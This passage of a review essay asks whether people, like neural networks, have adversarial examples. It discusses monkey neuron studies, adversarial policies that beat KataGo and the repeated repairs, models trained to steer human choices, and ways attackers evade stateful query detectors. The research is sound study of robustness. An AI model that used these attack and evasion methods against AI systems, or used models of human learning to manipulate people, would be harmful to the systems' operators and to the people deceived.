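The model generally predicted stronger and cleaner effects than the monkeys' brains showed. Some of the shortfall may come from how the model is fitted to the recordings, and more data might not remove it. In a simulation, the team replaced the monkey with units from the same network they used for the model, so an accurate fit was possible in principle. Even when they fitted the model with as much data as ImageNet offers, the ratio of intended effects to side effects was only a fifth of what the model predicted.

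Robust models seem to help with neurons as well as with people. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* reports that Prince and colleagues (2026) found robust models gave stronger control of neural responses than ordinary models did. Here too, the researchers used the models to design the pictures, and they saw the difference in the recorded responses.

Model predictions can be badly misleading without brain recordings to check them. McNeal and Ratan Murty (2025), in *Targeted Perturbations Reveal Brain-Like Local Coding Axes in Robustified, but Not Standard*, attacked models of human visual areas that respond to faces, bodies or scenes, which they had fitted to brain scans of four people. The models predicted responses to new photographs about equally well, but changes too small for people to notice could push their predictions to extremes. A change that strongly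 affected one ordinary model usually had little effect on the others. The models can't all be right about the same brain, so many of these apparent weaknesses must be in the models rather than the brain. Changes made using robust models had more effect on other models and were visibly related to the target, for example making a picture more face-like when the target was a face area. But nobody had yet shown the altered pictures to a person in a scanner.

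### From a driven neuron to a mistaken viewer

None of these experiments asked a monkey what it saw. The table separates what the researchers measured from what a model supplied.

| Work | Measured in a brain | Supplied by a model | Judgements by viewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ponce and colleagues | Responses of macaque neurons | The pictures | None |
| Bashivan and colleagues | Responses of neurons in an intermediate visual area | The pictures and the predicted responses | None |
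| Guo and colleagues | Responses at 21 IT sites | The direction of each change | People tried to detect the changes |
| *Noninvasive precision modulation* | Responses of small groups of IT sites | The changes and their predicted effects | None |
| McNeal and Ratan Murty | Human responses to unaltered photographs | Every effect of an altered photograph | People tried to detect the changes |
| Yuan and colleagues | Responses of macaque neurons that prefer faces | Some of the altered pictures | People, but not the monkeys, named the category |

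Guo and colleagues call their result an apparent paradox because primate vision seems robust but its individual neurons do not. They suggest that primates may recognise objects less robustly than people assume, or that the brain may correct these neurons' errors, either across the whole population of IT neurons or in a later area.

Lonnqvist, Machiraju and Herzog (2022), in *A comment on Guo et al. (2022)*, reply that there is no paradox. A system can be more or less robust than its individual neurons. They argue that if the monkey was not fooled, the result shows that a few IT neurons do not determine the category on their own. They assume it was not fooled, but neither side had data on what the monkey perceived.

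A simple model shows why their general point is right. Suppose a decision depends on the average response of 1,000 neurons, each with independent noise that has a standard deviation of 1. The noise in the average then has a standard deviation of about 0.03. An attack that raises one neuron's response by 5 would stand out in a recording from that neuron, but it hardly affects the decision because it moves the average by only 0.005. An attack that raises every neuron's response by 0.1 wouldn't stand out at any single neuron, but it could change the decision because it moves the average by 0.1, about three times the noise.

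An attacker faces a similar problem with real neurons, although they are not identical or independent. IT contains roughly 10 million neurons, according to *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, and the experiments controlled about ten sites at a time. A strong response from one neuron also doesn't reliably signal a particular object. *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds* notes that the same neuron may respond strongly to a centipede, a truck and a bridge. Making such a neuron fire would not necessarily make the animal see any of them.

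The altered photographs in *Noninvasive precision modulation* offer similar evidence. They looked nearly unchanged to the researchers, yet pushed activity at some sites beyond its normal range. The researchers suggest that many different states of IT may correspond to much the same perception, but they did not test this. If so, an attacker could change the neural activity a great deal without causing a mistake. However, a change that is hard to see could still bias a choice, as happened in the experiments with paired pictures.

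*Representation of white- and black-box adversarial examples in deep neural networks* (Han, Yoon and colleagues, 2019) reports a more direct test in people, in which 14 participants viewed 48 pictures in a brain scanner. The pictures appeared in four versions: unaltered, altered by either of two attacks on an ordinary network, or covered in random noise. Both attacks made the network label every picture "gibbon".

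The patterns of brain activity differed between the unaltered and altered pictures. The attacked pictures also produced patterns that somewhat resembled the network's own, which the unaltered and noisy pictures did not. But people's judgements were 96.6% to 99.2% accurate in all four conditions, with no significant differences. Altering a picture can therefore change the brain's response without causing an error in judgement.

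But the test was easy. People only had to say whether each picture matched the one before it in being animate or inanimate, and all the animate pictures were faces. Someone who mistook one animal for another would still have answered correctly. The scans were also noisy. Han and colleagues designed the changes to fool a network and didn't use brain recordings, so an attack based on such recordings might have a larger effect.

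Yuan and colleagues came closest to connecting neurons' responses with mistakes. They recorded from face-selective neurons in two macaques and trained a classifier to tell human faces from monkey faces using only those responses. It classified about 98% of unaltered faces correctly. The team then altered human faces in several ways to make them look like monkey faces.

One method used a model fitted to 22 neurons in one of the monkeys. It changed each human face until the model's predicted responses resembled the neurons' average response to monkey faces. At the largest size tested, a typical change of about 28 brightness levels per pixel, the classifier classified 19% of these pictures as monkey faces. People who saw the pictures online, with at least a second to look, called 64% of them monkey faces. Untargeted damage, such as blurring, fooled people at most 14% of the time. An attack built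 on 14 ordinary networks was largely ineffective on both people and neurons.

This is good evidence that a model of monkey neurons can help an attacker change what people say they see, but weaker evidence that the change in the neurons caused the mistake. The neurons were in monkeys, while people made the judgements, and the same pictures fooled people much more often than they fooled the classifier reading the neurons. Across individual pictures, the two effects were only modestly correlated. The monkeys only looked at the pictures, so nobody knows what they would have called them.

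The recordings did not always help, either. Blending a real face into a pattern of noise made people see a face 94% of the time, which was better than the neuron-based method.

Yuan and colleagues also estimated how large a change had to be to succeed half the time. Making people see a human face as a monkey face typically took a change of about 27 brightness levels with the best method, while ordinary networks needed only about 1.4. By this measure, people were about 19 times as robust. The team thinks such comparisons probably exaggerate the difference, because pictures were much easier to optimise against the networks than against primates. In the experiments by Gaziv and colleagues, where the surrogate was robust and the attacker had no contact with either target, people could withstand changes only about twice as large as a robust network could.

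## How much depends on the target staying frozen?

In almost every attack on a network described so far, the target was frozen, meaning it did not change or remember anything between attempts. People remember being fooled and warn each other. The board game Go helps show how much this difference matters, because researchers attacked a frozen Go program, then attacked it again after its developers had repaired it.

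### An opponent trained against a fixed copy of KataGo

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid, usually 19 lines by 19, and try to surround more of the board than their opponent. Stones that touch along the lines form a group, and a player captures a group by filling every empty point next to it. KataGo is a freely available program that plays far better than any person. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and its search looks ahead before each move. Researchers measure the search in visits, roughly the number of positions the program examines per move. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) estimate in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* that KataGo is better than any human player once it uses more than about 128 visits.

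Go programs usually learn by playing against themselves. Wang's team instead trained a program, the adversary, in games against a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary learned to make that particular opponent go wrong, which is similar to the aim of an adversarial example. The attack was not an adversarial example in the strict sense, because the adversary could only place stones or pass, like any other player. It had no original input to alter, and so no epsilon limiting the size of the change.

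The attackers could run KataGo's network on any position, but they did not use its parameters or gradients. Whenever the adversary looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

A program that knows nothing about Go would lose nearly every game to KataGo and learn little about how to win. The team therefore began training the adversary against an early, weak version of KataGo with no search. When the adversary was winning more than half its games, they switched to a stronger version. Later they raised the threshold to 75% and gave KataGo more and more search, up to 131,072 visits per move.

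The adversary trained for 545 million steps, or about 1 million games, compared with about 57 million games for KataGo. Games late in the adversary's training were slow because KataGo was searching so much, and the attack used about 14% as much computing as KataGo's training. The table shows how often the finished adversary won.

| KataGo's search per move | Games played | Games the adversary won |
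|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 visits | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million visits | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million visits | 50 | 72% |

At 10 million visits, KataGo needs more than an hour per move even on expensive home hardware, so extra search is not a practical defence.

The adversary plays badly by ordinary standards, and KataGo is soon far ahead. But the adversary also lures KataGo into building a ring-shaped group around a small cluster of the adversary's stones, then slowly surrounds the ring and captures it, which decides the game. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. In one game that Wang and colleagues analysed in detail, they thought that a player with only a few months' experience of Go might have found a move to save the ring.

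### A beginner beats the same adversary

Tony Wang, the paper's first author and a novice at Go, played the adversary twice and won by 36.5 and 65.5 points, according to *Human games*, a page on the project's website. The team also put the adversary on a public Go server for a month, where it ranked at about novice level after more than 2,300 games.

The adversary that beat KataGo, a superhuman program, lost to Tony Wang, a beginner. This is weaker support than it looks for premise 2, the claim that people are immune to attacks that fool machines, because the adversary was trained on a million games against KataGo and none against Wang. When it looked ahead, it also predicted Wang's moves as if he were KataGo playing without search.

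Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this is a significant flaw in the test, but they conjecture that an accurate model of the human player would not have helped the adversary much. *Human games* goes further and predicts that the adversary would still have lost. Wang and colleagues base their conjecture on the fact that the adversary transferred poorly even between versions of KataGo. It did well against one earlier version but badly against a much earlier and weaker one.

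They are probably right about this particular adversary. Its plan works only if the opponent fails to see that the ring is in danger, and predicting the opponent's moves better would not hide the danger. However, poor transfer also makes the match weak evidence about people, because the attack, like the panda picture, was built for a different target. To match the attack on KataGo, a new adversary would have to train in a million games against Tony Wang while he learned nothing from them.

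Some evidence also suggests that accurate prediction matters. A Go expert examined ten games that the adversary lost to KataGo. In four of them, the adversary could have captured the ring but let KataGo rescue it. Some of these mistakes happened because the adversary was predicting the moves of KataGo without search, which would not have attempted the rescue. In tests of an earlier version, the adversary won every game when it simulated KataGo's full search.

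Weak play can even be a defence. At one stage of training, the adversary improved against strong versions of KataGo but got worse against the weakest one. The expert thought the weak version had not seen the trap but made many unnecessary defensive moves, some of which happened to save it. Human beginners often play like this too.

On the public server, people had the advantage, because the adversary stayed frozen that month while they could adapt to it. Wang and colleagues point out that people who play an unchanging bot repeatedly and adjust their strategy are, in a sense, running an adversarial attack on it.

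### Finding a trick and using it

Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert on the team, studied the adversary's games and then used its strategy himself, without computer help during play. He won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, a version of KataGo and then the strongest bot available on the server. In the other game he captured the ring, but the bot had enough points elsewhere to win. He also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, an advantage that would let a human professional beat practically anyone.

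Pelrine also beat KataGo and another superhuman program, Leela Zero, at 100,000 visits per move. He won six of nine games against Leela Zero at 4,096 visits. The adversary had won only 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero, at up to 40,000 visits, while still predicting KataGo's moves. A person who understood the trick could adapt it to a new opponent much better than the program that discovered it.

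It took a million games against a target that never learned from them to find the trick, which one well-informed player could then use. People had been playing and studying with KataGo since 2019, but Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the weakness before. Years of ordinary play can therefore fail to reveal a weakness that a person can easily learn to use.

The ring attack is hard to find by accident because a player who gives up most of the board and then fails to capture the ring loses badly. The adversary used several less effective tricks before it switched to the ring attack about halfway through training, and it did poorly against versions of KataGo with search until it had trained for nearly 500 million steps.

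The bot's inability to learn also helped Pelrine once he knew the trick, because JBXKata005 was as easy to fool in the fifteenth game as in the first. A human who lost this way would surely have reviewed the game to find out what went wrong.

### Repairing KataGo

KataGo improved only because people changed it, and the attackers made the first repair. Their earliest adversary tricked KataGo into passing too soon, which ended the game while KataGo was behind under the scoring rules in use. It was trained with only 0.13% of KataGo's training budget, and it won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. The attackers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing early, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games in the next test.

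Wang and colleagues found the ring attack by repeating the training against the repaired program. The repair had also created a new weakness. In positions where the best move was to pass, the repaired KataGo had to play a damaging move instead. Another adversary learned to set up such positions.

KataGo's developer, David Wu, began the next repair in December 2022. He spent several hours choosing positions from the ring attack, and KataGo started about 0.08% of its practice games from them. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of its 50 games against a new KataGo network at 32 visits. The researchers then trained the adversary further against the repaired networks, using about half as much computing again as the original attack. It won 47% of 400 games against the same network at 4,096 visits, still by capturing rings.

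Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested whether a more thorough defence would work. They first attacked newer versions of KataGo, which had more than twice as much training on ring positions. One new adversary won 65% of its games against the network from December 2023. Wu added examples of that attack to the training, but another adversary won 56% of its games against the network from May 2024, even at 65,536 visits. A third used a completely different trick, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones.

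The second defence took nine rounds. In each round they trained KataGo against the latest adversary, then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo. The final KataGo lost only a few percent of its games to the earlier adversaries, but the last adversary beat it in 42% of games at 65,536 visits. Another adversary, trained separately with less than 5% of the defender's computing, won 81% at 512 visits, though only 4% at 4,096.

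The third defence was a new kind of network. Wu had suggested that KataGo's convolutional network judged groups with a local method that failed on large ones. For example, a network that passes a count of empty points from stone to stone might count the same points repeatedly when the stones form a ring. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a Go program built on a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. The program reached the level of top human players, but a version of the ring adversary adapted to it won 78% of the games between them. The weakness may come from self-play rather than from the convolutional design, since a program that only plays itself rarely has to deal with such rings.

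Defending against any one fixed attack took little computing. In the nine-round contest, the attacks took 18 times as much computing as the repairs. Defending was hard because the attacker always had the last turn, against a defender that had stopped learning. A network that had learned to stop one ring attack also often lost to the next, even though people found the attacks only subtly different and about equally easy to stop.

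These results show that a repaired system can pass every test based on old attacks and still fail soon after someone starts searching for new ones. They cover networks up to May 2024, so they don't show whether newer Go programs have the same weakness.

### A professional with no memory of the last game

Pelrine's wins led to an online debate in 2023 about whether people might have similar weaknesses. One side could imagine a bizarre sequence of moves that disabled a Go professional, perhaps by causing a seizure, but found it much harder to believe in a trick that another person could easily learn and use to win.

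The other side answered with a thought experiment. Suppose a program plays a professional, then travels back in time and plays the same professional again, millions of times over, and a good amateur studies the games. The amateur might find a type of position that the professional misjudges every time, or there might be no such blind spot, and nobody has been able to check.

Erasing the professional's memory after each game would have the same effect as time travel, but at eight one-hour games a day, the million games the adversary needed would take about 350 years. The attack on KataGo also had the advantage of starting against early versions of the program, so the human equivalent would include practice games against the professional as a child.

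The first of the sceptics' two main replies was that people have strong incentives to find each other's weaknesses, so if a person could learn such a trick, somebody would already have found it. KataGo is a partial counterexample, because its weakness was easy to use and still went unnoticed for years. But people have played Go against each other for far longer than they have played KataGo, and professionals study their rivals closely. Chess players, for example, prepare openings that are not objectively best but should give a particular opponent trouble. Such preparation finds real weaknesses, but none that would let a beginner beat a champion.

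I think the sceptics are right that this long search is evidence against simple, devastating tricks. It is weaker evidence against complicated ones, especially those that lose badly until every part is in place.

The second reply was that a professional might fall for a trick once but probably not twice. A person who loses in a strange way can work out what happened and tell others, whereas KataGo keeps losing until somebody retrains it. Human learning is unreliable, since some people fall for the same kind of fraud or manipulation repeatedly, but the difference is still real. A simple calculation shows how much it could matter.

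Suppose a trick works half the time on someone who has never seen it, and each success halves the chance of it working again. On average, fooling this person once takes two attempts, fooling them a second time takes four more, and the next three successes take 8, 16 and 32. A hundred attempts would fool them about five times, compared with about 50 times for a frozen target. The numbers are only illustrative, but they show why it would be so hard to train an adversary against someone who learns, because the adversary improves by repeating tricks that worked, and those tricks would soon stop working.

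Learning doesn't protect people the first time they see the trick, though, and it would still work on half of all newcomers. Premise 2 is about whether small changes fool people at all, so someone who is fooled only once is still a counterexample. Memory makes such weaknesses harder to find and to exploit repeatedly, but it doesn't show that they are absent.

### Attacking people while they learn

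Attackers can get some of the benefits of erasing a person's memory by building a model of how people learn. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, did this for three simple tasks. They considered it impractical to train an adversary directly on people, so their method had three steps:

1. Record many people doing the task under ordinary conditions, and train a network to predict each person's next choice from their earlier choices and rewards.
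2. Freeze that network's parameters and train an adversary against it.
3. Test the adversary on new people.

The network in step 1 has an internal state that changes after every choice, so it imitates a person who is learning. Freezing its parameters fixes how it learns, and the attacker can restart it as often as they like. The restarted network resembles the professional with no memory of the last game, except that it is a model rather than a person.

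| Task | People used to build the model | People tested | Result with the adversary | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose one of two squares | 484 | 157 | 70% of choices were the adversary's target | 50% if people had no preference |
| Press a key or hold back | 770 | 139 | 11.7 errors per person | 9.5 errors with a random order |
| Invest money with a partner | 232 | 209 | The adversary earned significantly more | A partner who repaid at random |

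In the first task, people repeatedly chose between a left and a right square, and saw a smiling face if their choice earned a reward. The adversary's goal was to make them prefer one target square, but it had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each. It began by rewarding the target. Once a person had settled on the target, the adversary assigned rewards to the other square when the person was unlikely to choose that square, so most of those rewards went unseen. If the person drifted away from the target, the adversary briefly rewarded it more often.

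As with KataGo, the attacks did much worse against systems they weren't trained on. Dezfouli and colleagues also trained an adversary against a simple learning algorithm, and it got the algorithm to choose the target side 73.4% of the time. When they swapped the two adversaries, the one built for people got the algorithm to choose the target only 55.2% of the time, and the one built for the algorithm managed 58.1% against the model of human choice.

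In the second task, people had to press a key when they saw a common shape but not when they saw a rare one. The adversary put more of the rare shapes towards the end, when people were more likely to make mistakes. The effect was small, about two extra errors per person, but the adversary could change only the order of the 350 trials and received no information about how each person was responding.

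In each of the third task's ten rounds, a person received 20 units of money and could send some to a partner. The experimenters tripled whatever the person sent, and the partner decided how much to return. The adversary, playing the partner, repaid generously at first to build trust, then cut repayments sharply and returned nothing in the last round. A second adversary, trained to equalize the two players' final earnings, left a smaller gap between those earnings than random repayments did.

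These experiments are good evidence that attackers can use a frozen model to influence people who learn, but weaker evidence about adversarial examples. Someone who keeps choosing the square that has been rewarded is responding sensibly to misleading evidence, not misjudging a picture. The 50% baseline is also what we would expect from people with no preference, not a result measured in a group with randomly placed rewards. The errors in the second task are clearer mistakes, and that task used a random order for comparison.

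The first task also shows that learning can be a weakness. A person who ignored the rewards and alternated between the squares would have chosen the target half the time, whatever the adversary did. The closest attack on machines is data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the examples a model learns from. A target that keeps learning is harder to fool with old tricks, but an attacker can also manipulate what it learns.

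### Machines that remember

A machine does not have to stay frozen either. Tseng and colleagues suggest that Go programs might resist attack better if they changed while an adversary was still learning to beat them, although they did not test this. They cite work by Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2020) on stateful detection, in which a defence records earlier queries and checks them for signs of an attack.

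Such a record could expose many query attacks on image classifiers. HopSkipJump, for example, sends thousands of almost identical pictures to find where the label changes. Few ordinary users would do that, so a service that compared each new picture with recent ones could block the account or stop giving useful answers. But this would do little against someone who sends a single finished picture built on a surrogate model, and an attacker with a private copy of the target could practise without leaving any record. An attacker might also spread the queries over many accounts.

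Such a detector does not change the classifier behind it, which would still mislabel the finished adversarial image. The detector makes the weakness harder to find without removing it. It is therefore useful to ask what changes after a successful attack, and who changes it.

| Target | What changes after it is fooled | Who or what makes the change |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen network | Nothing | Nobody |
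| Network with a query detector | The record of queries, and perhaps the attacker's access | The detector |
| Retrained network | The network's parameters | Developers, who choose the examples and run the training |
| Network that updates itself during use | Its parameters | Its own learning process |
| Person | Memory, and often strategy | The person, sometimes with advice from others |

KataGo's recovery from the ring attack belongs in the third row because somebody had to notice the losses, choose the positions and start the training. Saying that KataGo learned from its defeats would be misleading, like crediting a person with discovering a fraud that their bank had warned them about. A fair comparison could let both sides learn by themselves or give both outside help, but it should not help only one.

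Outside help works differently for people and networks. A novice needs only a short explanation to defend against the ring attack, according to Tseng and colleagues, while KataGo needed a great many practice games and remained vulnerable to variations. But developers need to repair a network only once and can then give the new version to everyone, whereas people have to learn the defence one at a time.

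## Could people have adversarial examples that nobody has been able to find?

A picture that would fool a person might exist even if no attacker could find it. The claim that people have no adversarial examples could mean that no such picture exists, or only that nobody can produce one.

Garg, Jha and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness*, proved that a classifier can have adversarial examples that realistic attackers can't find. They took a classifier that small changes can fool and attached a digital signature to each input. A digital signature is a short code that anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can easily produce. The new classifier rejects any input whose signature doesn't match, and otherwise gives the old classifier's answer. The old adversarial examples still exist, because each has a valid signature among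 the possible codes. An attacker with unlimited computing power could try every code, but a realistic attacker would have to forge one, which cryptographers believe is infeasible. In another version, where the classifier must always give one of two labels, attackers with unlimited computing power can make it wrong about half the time, but realistic attackers almost never fool it.

Human vision has no secret key, and Garg and colleagues leave open whether ordinary image classifiers could be protected this way. The attackers in their proof lack computing power, while attackers of people mostly lack access. Still, the proof shows that adversarial examples can exist even when every feasible attack fails to find them.

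### The crocodile conjecture

Wichmann and Geirhos accept that the question is strictly speaking open, but they consider it "exceedingly unlikely" that people have proper adversarial examples. By changing each pixel value in a photograph of bananas by at most 1% of its range, they made an ordinary ResNet-50 label the bananas a baseball, a power drill or an African crocodile. They believe no change of this size would make a person see a crocodile, and call this the crocodile conjecture.

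They also describe a test that could prove them wrong. A person would look directly at the picture for at least 100 to 200 milliseconds and then choose between "banana" and "crocodile", with the same 1% limit. They do not say how often the person would have to choose "crocodile". This matters because changes of 2 brightness levels, which are within the limit, have already shifted people's choices by about 2 percentage points in side-by-side comparisons. A shift that small would hardly count as seeing a crocodile, so a reasonable threshold would be that people choose "crocodile" more often than "banana".

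Wichmann and Geirhos exclude three kinds of picture that people sometimes offer as human adversarial examples:

- **Hard images** are unaltered pictures that are difficult to recognise. Mistakes on them are a normal part of perception.
- **Ambiguous images**, such as the drawing that looks like both a duck and a rabbit, support two readings from the start. Attacks on networks work on ordinary photographs that are not ambiguous.
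- **Visual illusions** depend on very particular arrangements of shapes. An adversarial example for people would be a new kind of illusion, but no known illusion is a tiny change that turns an arbitrary picture into something else.

Wichmann and Geirhos deny that tiny changes could turn *any* picture into *any* other category for a person. The same would be true of the robust Swin-L, since an attacker with full access changed its answer on only 26% of images, even when allowed changes of up to about 1.6%. People could therefore be just as vulnerable as that network, and the conjecture would still hold.

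The 1% limit is at least large enough to test on a screen. Zhou and Firestone point out that many changes like the one to the panda are too small to alter any pixel on a real monitor, so people's resistance to them may reveal nothing about how people recognise objects. Within a 1% limit, each of the 150,528 values in a 224-by-224-pixel colour picture can change by up to 2 levels in either direction on an ordinary screen. With five options per value, the number of possible changes has more than 105,000 digits. Nobody could show a person more than a tiny fraction of them.

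### What would count as a mistake?

Borji (2022), in *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?*, objects that Elsayed and colleagues' definition of an adversarial example departs from the usual formula because it requires a mistake but not an invisible change. Borji adds that human errors are less surprising when the change is visible. But the usual formula limits the size of the change without mentioning visibility, and Borji argues in the same essay that researchers should stop insisting on imperceptible changes. Borji's stronger point is that a large enough change could probably make people give any answer, so evidence of human mistakes means little unless the size of the change is known.

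Elsayed and colleagues use much the same formula as Wichmann and Geirhos, comparing the answer to the altered picture with the label of the original. The two groups disagree mainly about how small the change must be, how long people should look and whether the attack must work on arbitrary pictures.

Other definitions would settle the question without an experiment. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) distinguish three definitions in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, and the textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) gives a stricter one. In the table, $x$ is the original picture, $x'$ the altered one, $f$ the viewer's answer and $c$ the correct label. The last column shows what happens if the correct label is whatever people answer, so that $f = c$.

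| Definition | Condition | If people's answers are correct by definition |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction change | $f(x') \neq f(x)$ | Every changed answer counts |
| Corrupted instance | $f(x') \neq c(x)$ | Every changed answer counts |
| Error region | $f(x') \neq c(x')$ | Nothing can count |
| Textbook definition | $f(x) = c(x) = c(x')$ but $f(x') \neq c(x')$ | Nothing can count |

When a small change to a picture of a panda fools a network, people can check that the picture still shows a panda, so it rarely matters how the correct answer is defined. Testing people requires a way to decide what the altered picture shows without relying on the answers being tested.

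### Has the picture fooled people or changed class?

Elsayed and colleagues avoided this problem by testing hurried viewers. People with unlimited time still saw a cat, so a hurried person who answered "dog" had made a mistake. If people with unlimited time also answered "dog", there would be no other viewers to correct them. The team acknowledged that future attacks on people with unlimited time would need a better source of correct labels than human judgement.

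*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* counts an attacked picture as invalid if people and a robust model give it the same label and that label differs from the original. This implies that neither the people nor the model made a mistake, but if the original label still applies, both were wrong.

One possible standard for the right answer is what stood in front of the camera. This works well for small changes but fails if someone paints a gibbon over a photographed panda. The size of the change is not a perfect guide either. Borji notes in a 2022 essay that rotating a picture slightly can change its pixel values a lot while people hardly notice, and that removing a few important edges can do the opposite.

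A network can also keep giving a picture's original label after the picture has changed so much that the right answer is "I can't tell". In *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, Borji (2026) made large changes to small colour photographs while keeping a network's answer the same. The network gave the original label every time, with almost complete confidence, but a separately trained network did so only 48.5% of the time. Five people in a pilot also found the changed pictures harder to recognise.

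The 1% limit removes most of the difficulty for the bananas. If a change that small made everyone answer "crocodile", it would be odd to say that the photograph now showed a crocodile, since its pixel values would be almost identical to the original's. If the correct answer were defined as whatever unhurried people agree on, premise 2, the claim that small changes do not fool people, would be true by definition rather than a discovery about human vision.

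### Does high-dimensional geometry make adversarial examples inevitable?

Some theorems about adversarial examples cover every possible classifier, which would include human vision. They rely on the fact that in a space with many dimensions, most of a region's volume lies near its edge. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, considered a class whose label the classifier gives to at most half of all possible pictures. They calculated the chance that a random picture from this class is either misclassified already or has an adversarial example within a total change of $\epsilon$. With a correction by Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues, this chance is at least

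$$1 - U\,\frac{e^{-\pi\epsilon^2}}{2\pi\epsilon}.$$

Here $U$ is the highest density of the class, a measure of how tightly its pictures cluster. If the pictures were spread evenly over all possible pictures, $U$ would be 1, and a change of total size 1, less than half the size of the change to the panda, would be enough for more than 99% of them.

Real photographs cluster far too tightly for this bound to be useful. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues estimated the volume that several classes of picture occupy. For photographs of vegetable seeds, 96 pixels square, their average implies that $U$ is at least about $e^{80{,}000}$. The formula then guarantees nothing until $\epsilon$ reaches about 160, and turning an entirely black picture white is a change of only 166. The volume estimates are rough, because the team had to add many rotated, cropped and compressed copies of each photograph, but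 the bound would be useless even if the estimates were far off.

In *Image classifiers can not be made robust to small perturbations*, Dai and Gifford (2021) count all possible pictures, so their theorem needs no assumptions about photographs. They apply it to people by imagining someone in a room who labels pictures on a monitor, with a record that ensures a repeated picture gets the same label. Suppose this person leaves at least half of all possible pictures unlabelled because they look like static. The theorem then implies that more than 99% of the labelled pictures can be turned into unlabelled ones by changing about 630 of the 150,528 values in a 224-by-224-pixel colour picture.

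The theorem doesn't settle whether a faint change can turn bananas into a crocodile. The attacker may change each of those 630 values completely, which is almost enough to draw a thin line across the picture, and Dai and Gifford have clearly visible changes in mind. Ordinary photographs are also a negligible share of all possible pictures, and most of the labelled pictures would probably be so noisy that a person could only just recognise them.

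A result from Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, bears more directly on people, who do make mistakes on noisy pictures. Suppose that random noise with a standard deviation of $\sigma$ at each value makes a system wrong on a fraction $\mu$ of the noisy versions of a picture, where $\mu$ is below one half. Then at least half of the noisy versions lie within

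$$-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

of an error, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. If $\sigma$ is 0.1 and the system errs 1% of the time, this distance is 0.23. In a 224-pixel colour picture, the noise itself moves the picture by about 39, so the nearest error is usually more than 160 times closer.

If people answered as consistently as networks, the formula would prove that tiny changes to the noisy pictures can fool them, though not that tiny changes to the clean photograph can. But a person's 1% of errors might be random slips that could happen on any picture. In that case, there might be no picture on which a wrong answer is the most likely one, and the formula would not apply.

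Geometric arguments don't show that people are safe from adversarial examples either. Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, proved that a robust classifier exists if each class occupies a tiny region well away from the others. They cite human vision as an example of a robust classifier, but whether human vision is robust is the question here. Their proof also doesn't show that any particular system has learned to be robust. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues trained 192 networks on tightly clustered classes and still found that adversarial examples were generally easier to make at higher resolutions.

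### Do shared mistakes reveal hidden flaws?

Image changes computed on neural networks can also influence people a little. When the same change pushes very different systems towards "cat", the most likely explanation is that it contains something cat-like that any competent viewer might use. On this view, successful transfer reveals shared features rather than strange hidden flaws, so the small effect on people is weaker evidence that a better attack would influence them a lot.

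Some evidence suggests that attacks may need to contain more real features of the target object when they have to fool more systems. Elsayed and colleagues point to attacks that other researchers designed to work from many viewpoints or on many models. One made networks classify a cat as a computer, and another was a patch that made them classify images as a toaster. In both cases, the changes contained shapes that looked to people like parts of the target object.

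But shared mistakes do not always require shared features. Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, proved that, under certain assumptions about how images are generated, some changes fool several different classifiers with low error rates. And a response based on a shared feature is still a mistake if it lets a faint trace of a cat outweigh a clear picture of an omelette.

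Testing people with attacks built on artificial neural networks is a poor way to find flaws peculiar to human vision, because those attacks would probably miss them. Recordings from monkeys provide more direct evidence. Small changes to an image can strongly affect individual neurons, but nobody knows whether those changes would alter what the animal sees.

### Shape, noise and the long history of deception

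Wichmann and Geirhos's main positive argument is that people recognise objects largely by shape, which tiny changes leave almost intact. They cite an experiment with pictures that combined one object's shape with another's texture, such as a cat's outline with an elephant's skin. People nearly always went by the shape, while ordinary networks went by the texture 57% to 83% of the time.

People rely more on shape than ordinary networks do, which is a good reason to doubt that the attacks that work on those networks would work on people. It is weaker evidence against attacks in general, because attackers have fooled both CLIP and robust models, which Wichmann and Geirhos count among the networks that rely more on shape. These models still rely on texture much more than people do, however. An attack might also disturb how the brain detects edges while leaving the edges in the picture almost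 unchanged.

Noise in the brain and constant eye movements might also protect people, but a failed experiment can't show whether they do so or only make an attack harder to find.

Artists, magicians, forgers and camouflage designers have also spent centuries looking for ways to deceive the eye. Borji argues that creating an illusion takes skill and effort, while a single gradient step can fool a network. Attackers do succeed more easily against networks, but much of that difference could come from having the gradient. As in Go, the long search is good evidence that no simple, powerful tricks remain undiscovered, but very weak evidence against faint patterns that nobody could have designed by hand.

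The arguments make it look unlikely that tiny changes could make a person see any picture as anything. They provide much less evidence about whether such changes exist for some pictures and some pairs of classes.

### How much should a failed search change anyone's mind?

Bayes' rule gives a way to weigh a failed search. Let $p$ be the probability, before the search, that some change within the 1% limit would make a particular person usually answer "crocodile" to a particular picture of bananas. Let $s$ be the power of the search, meaning the chance that it would find such a change if one existed. If the search never reports a false success, the probability after it fails is

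$$\frac{p(1-s)}{p(1-s) + (1-p)}.$$

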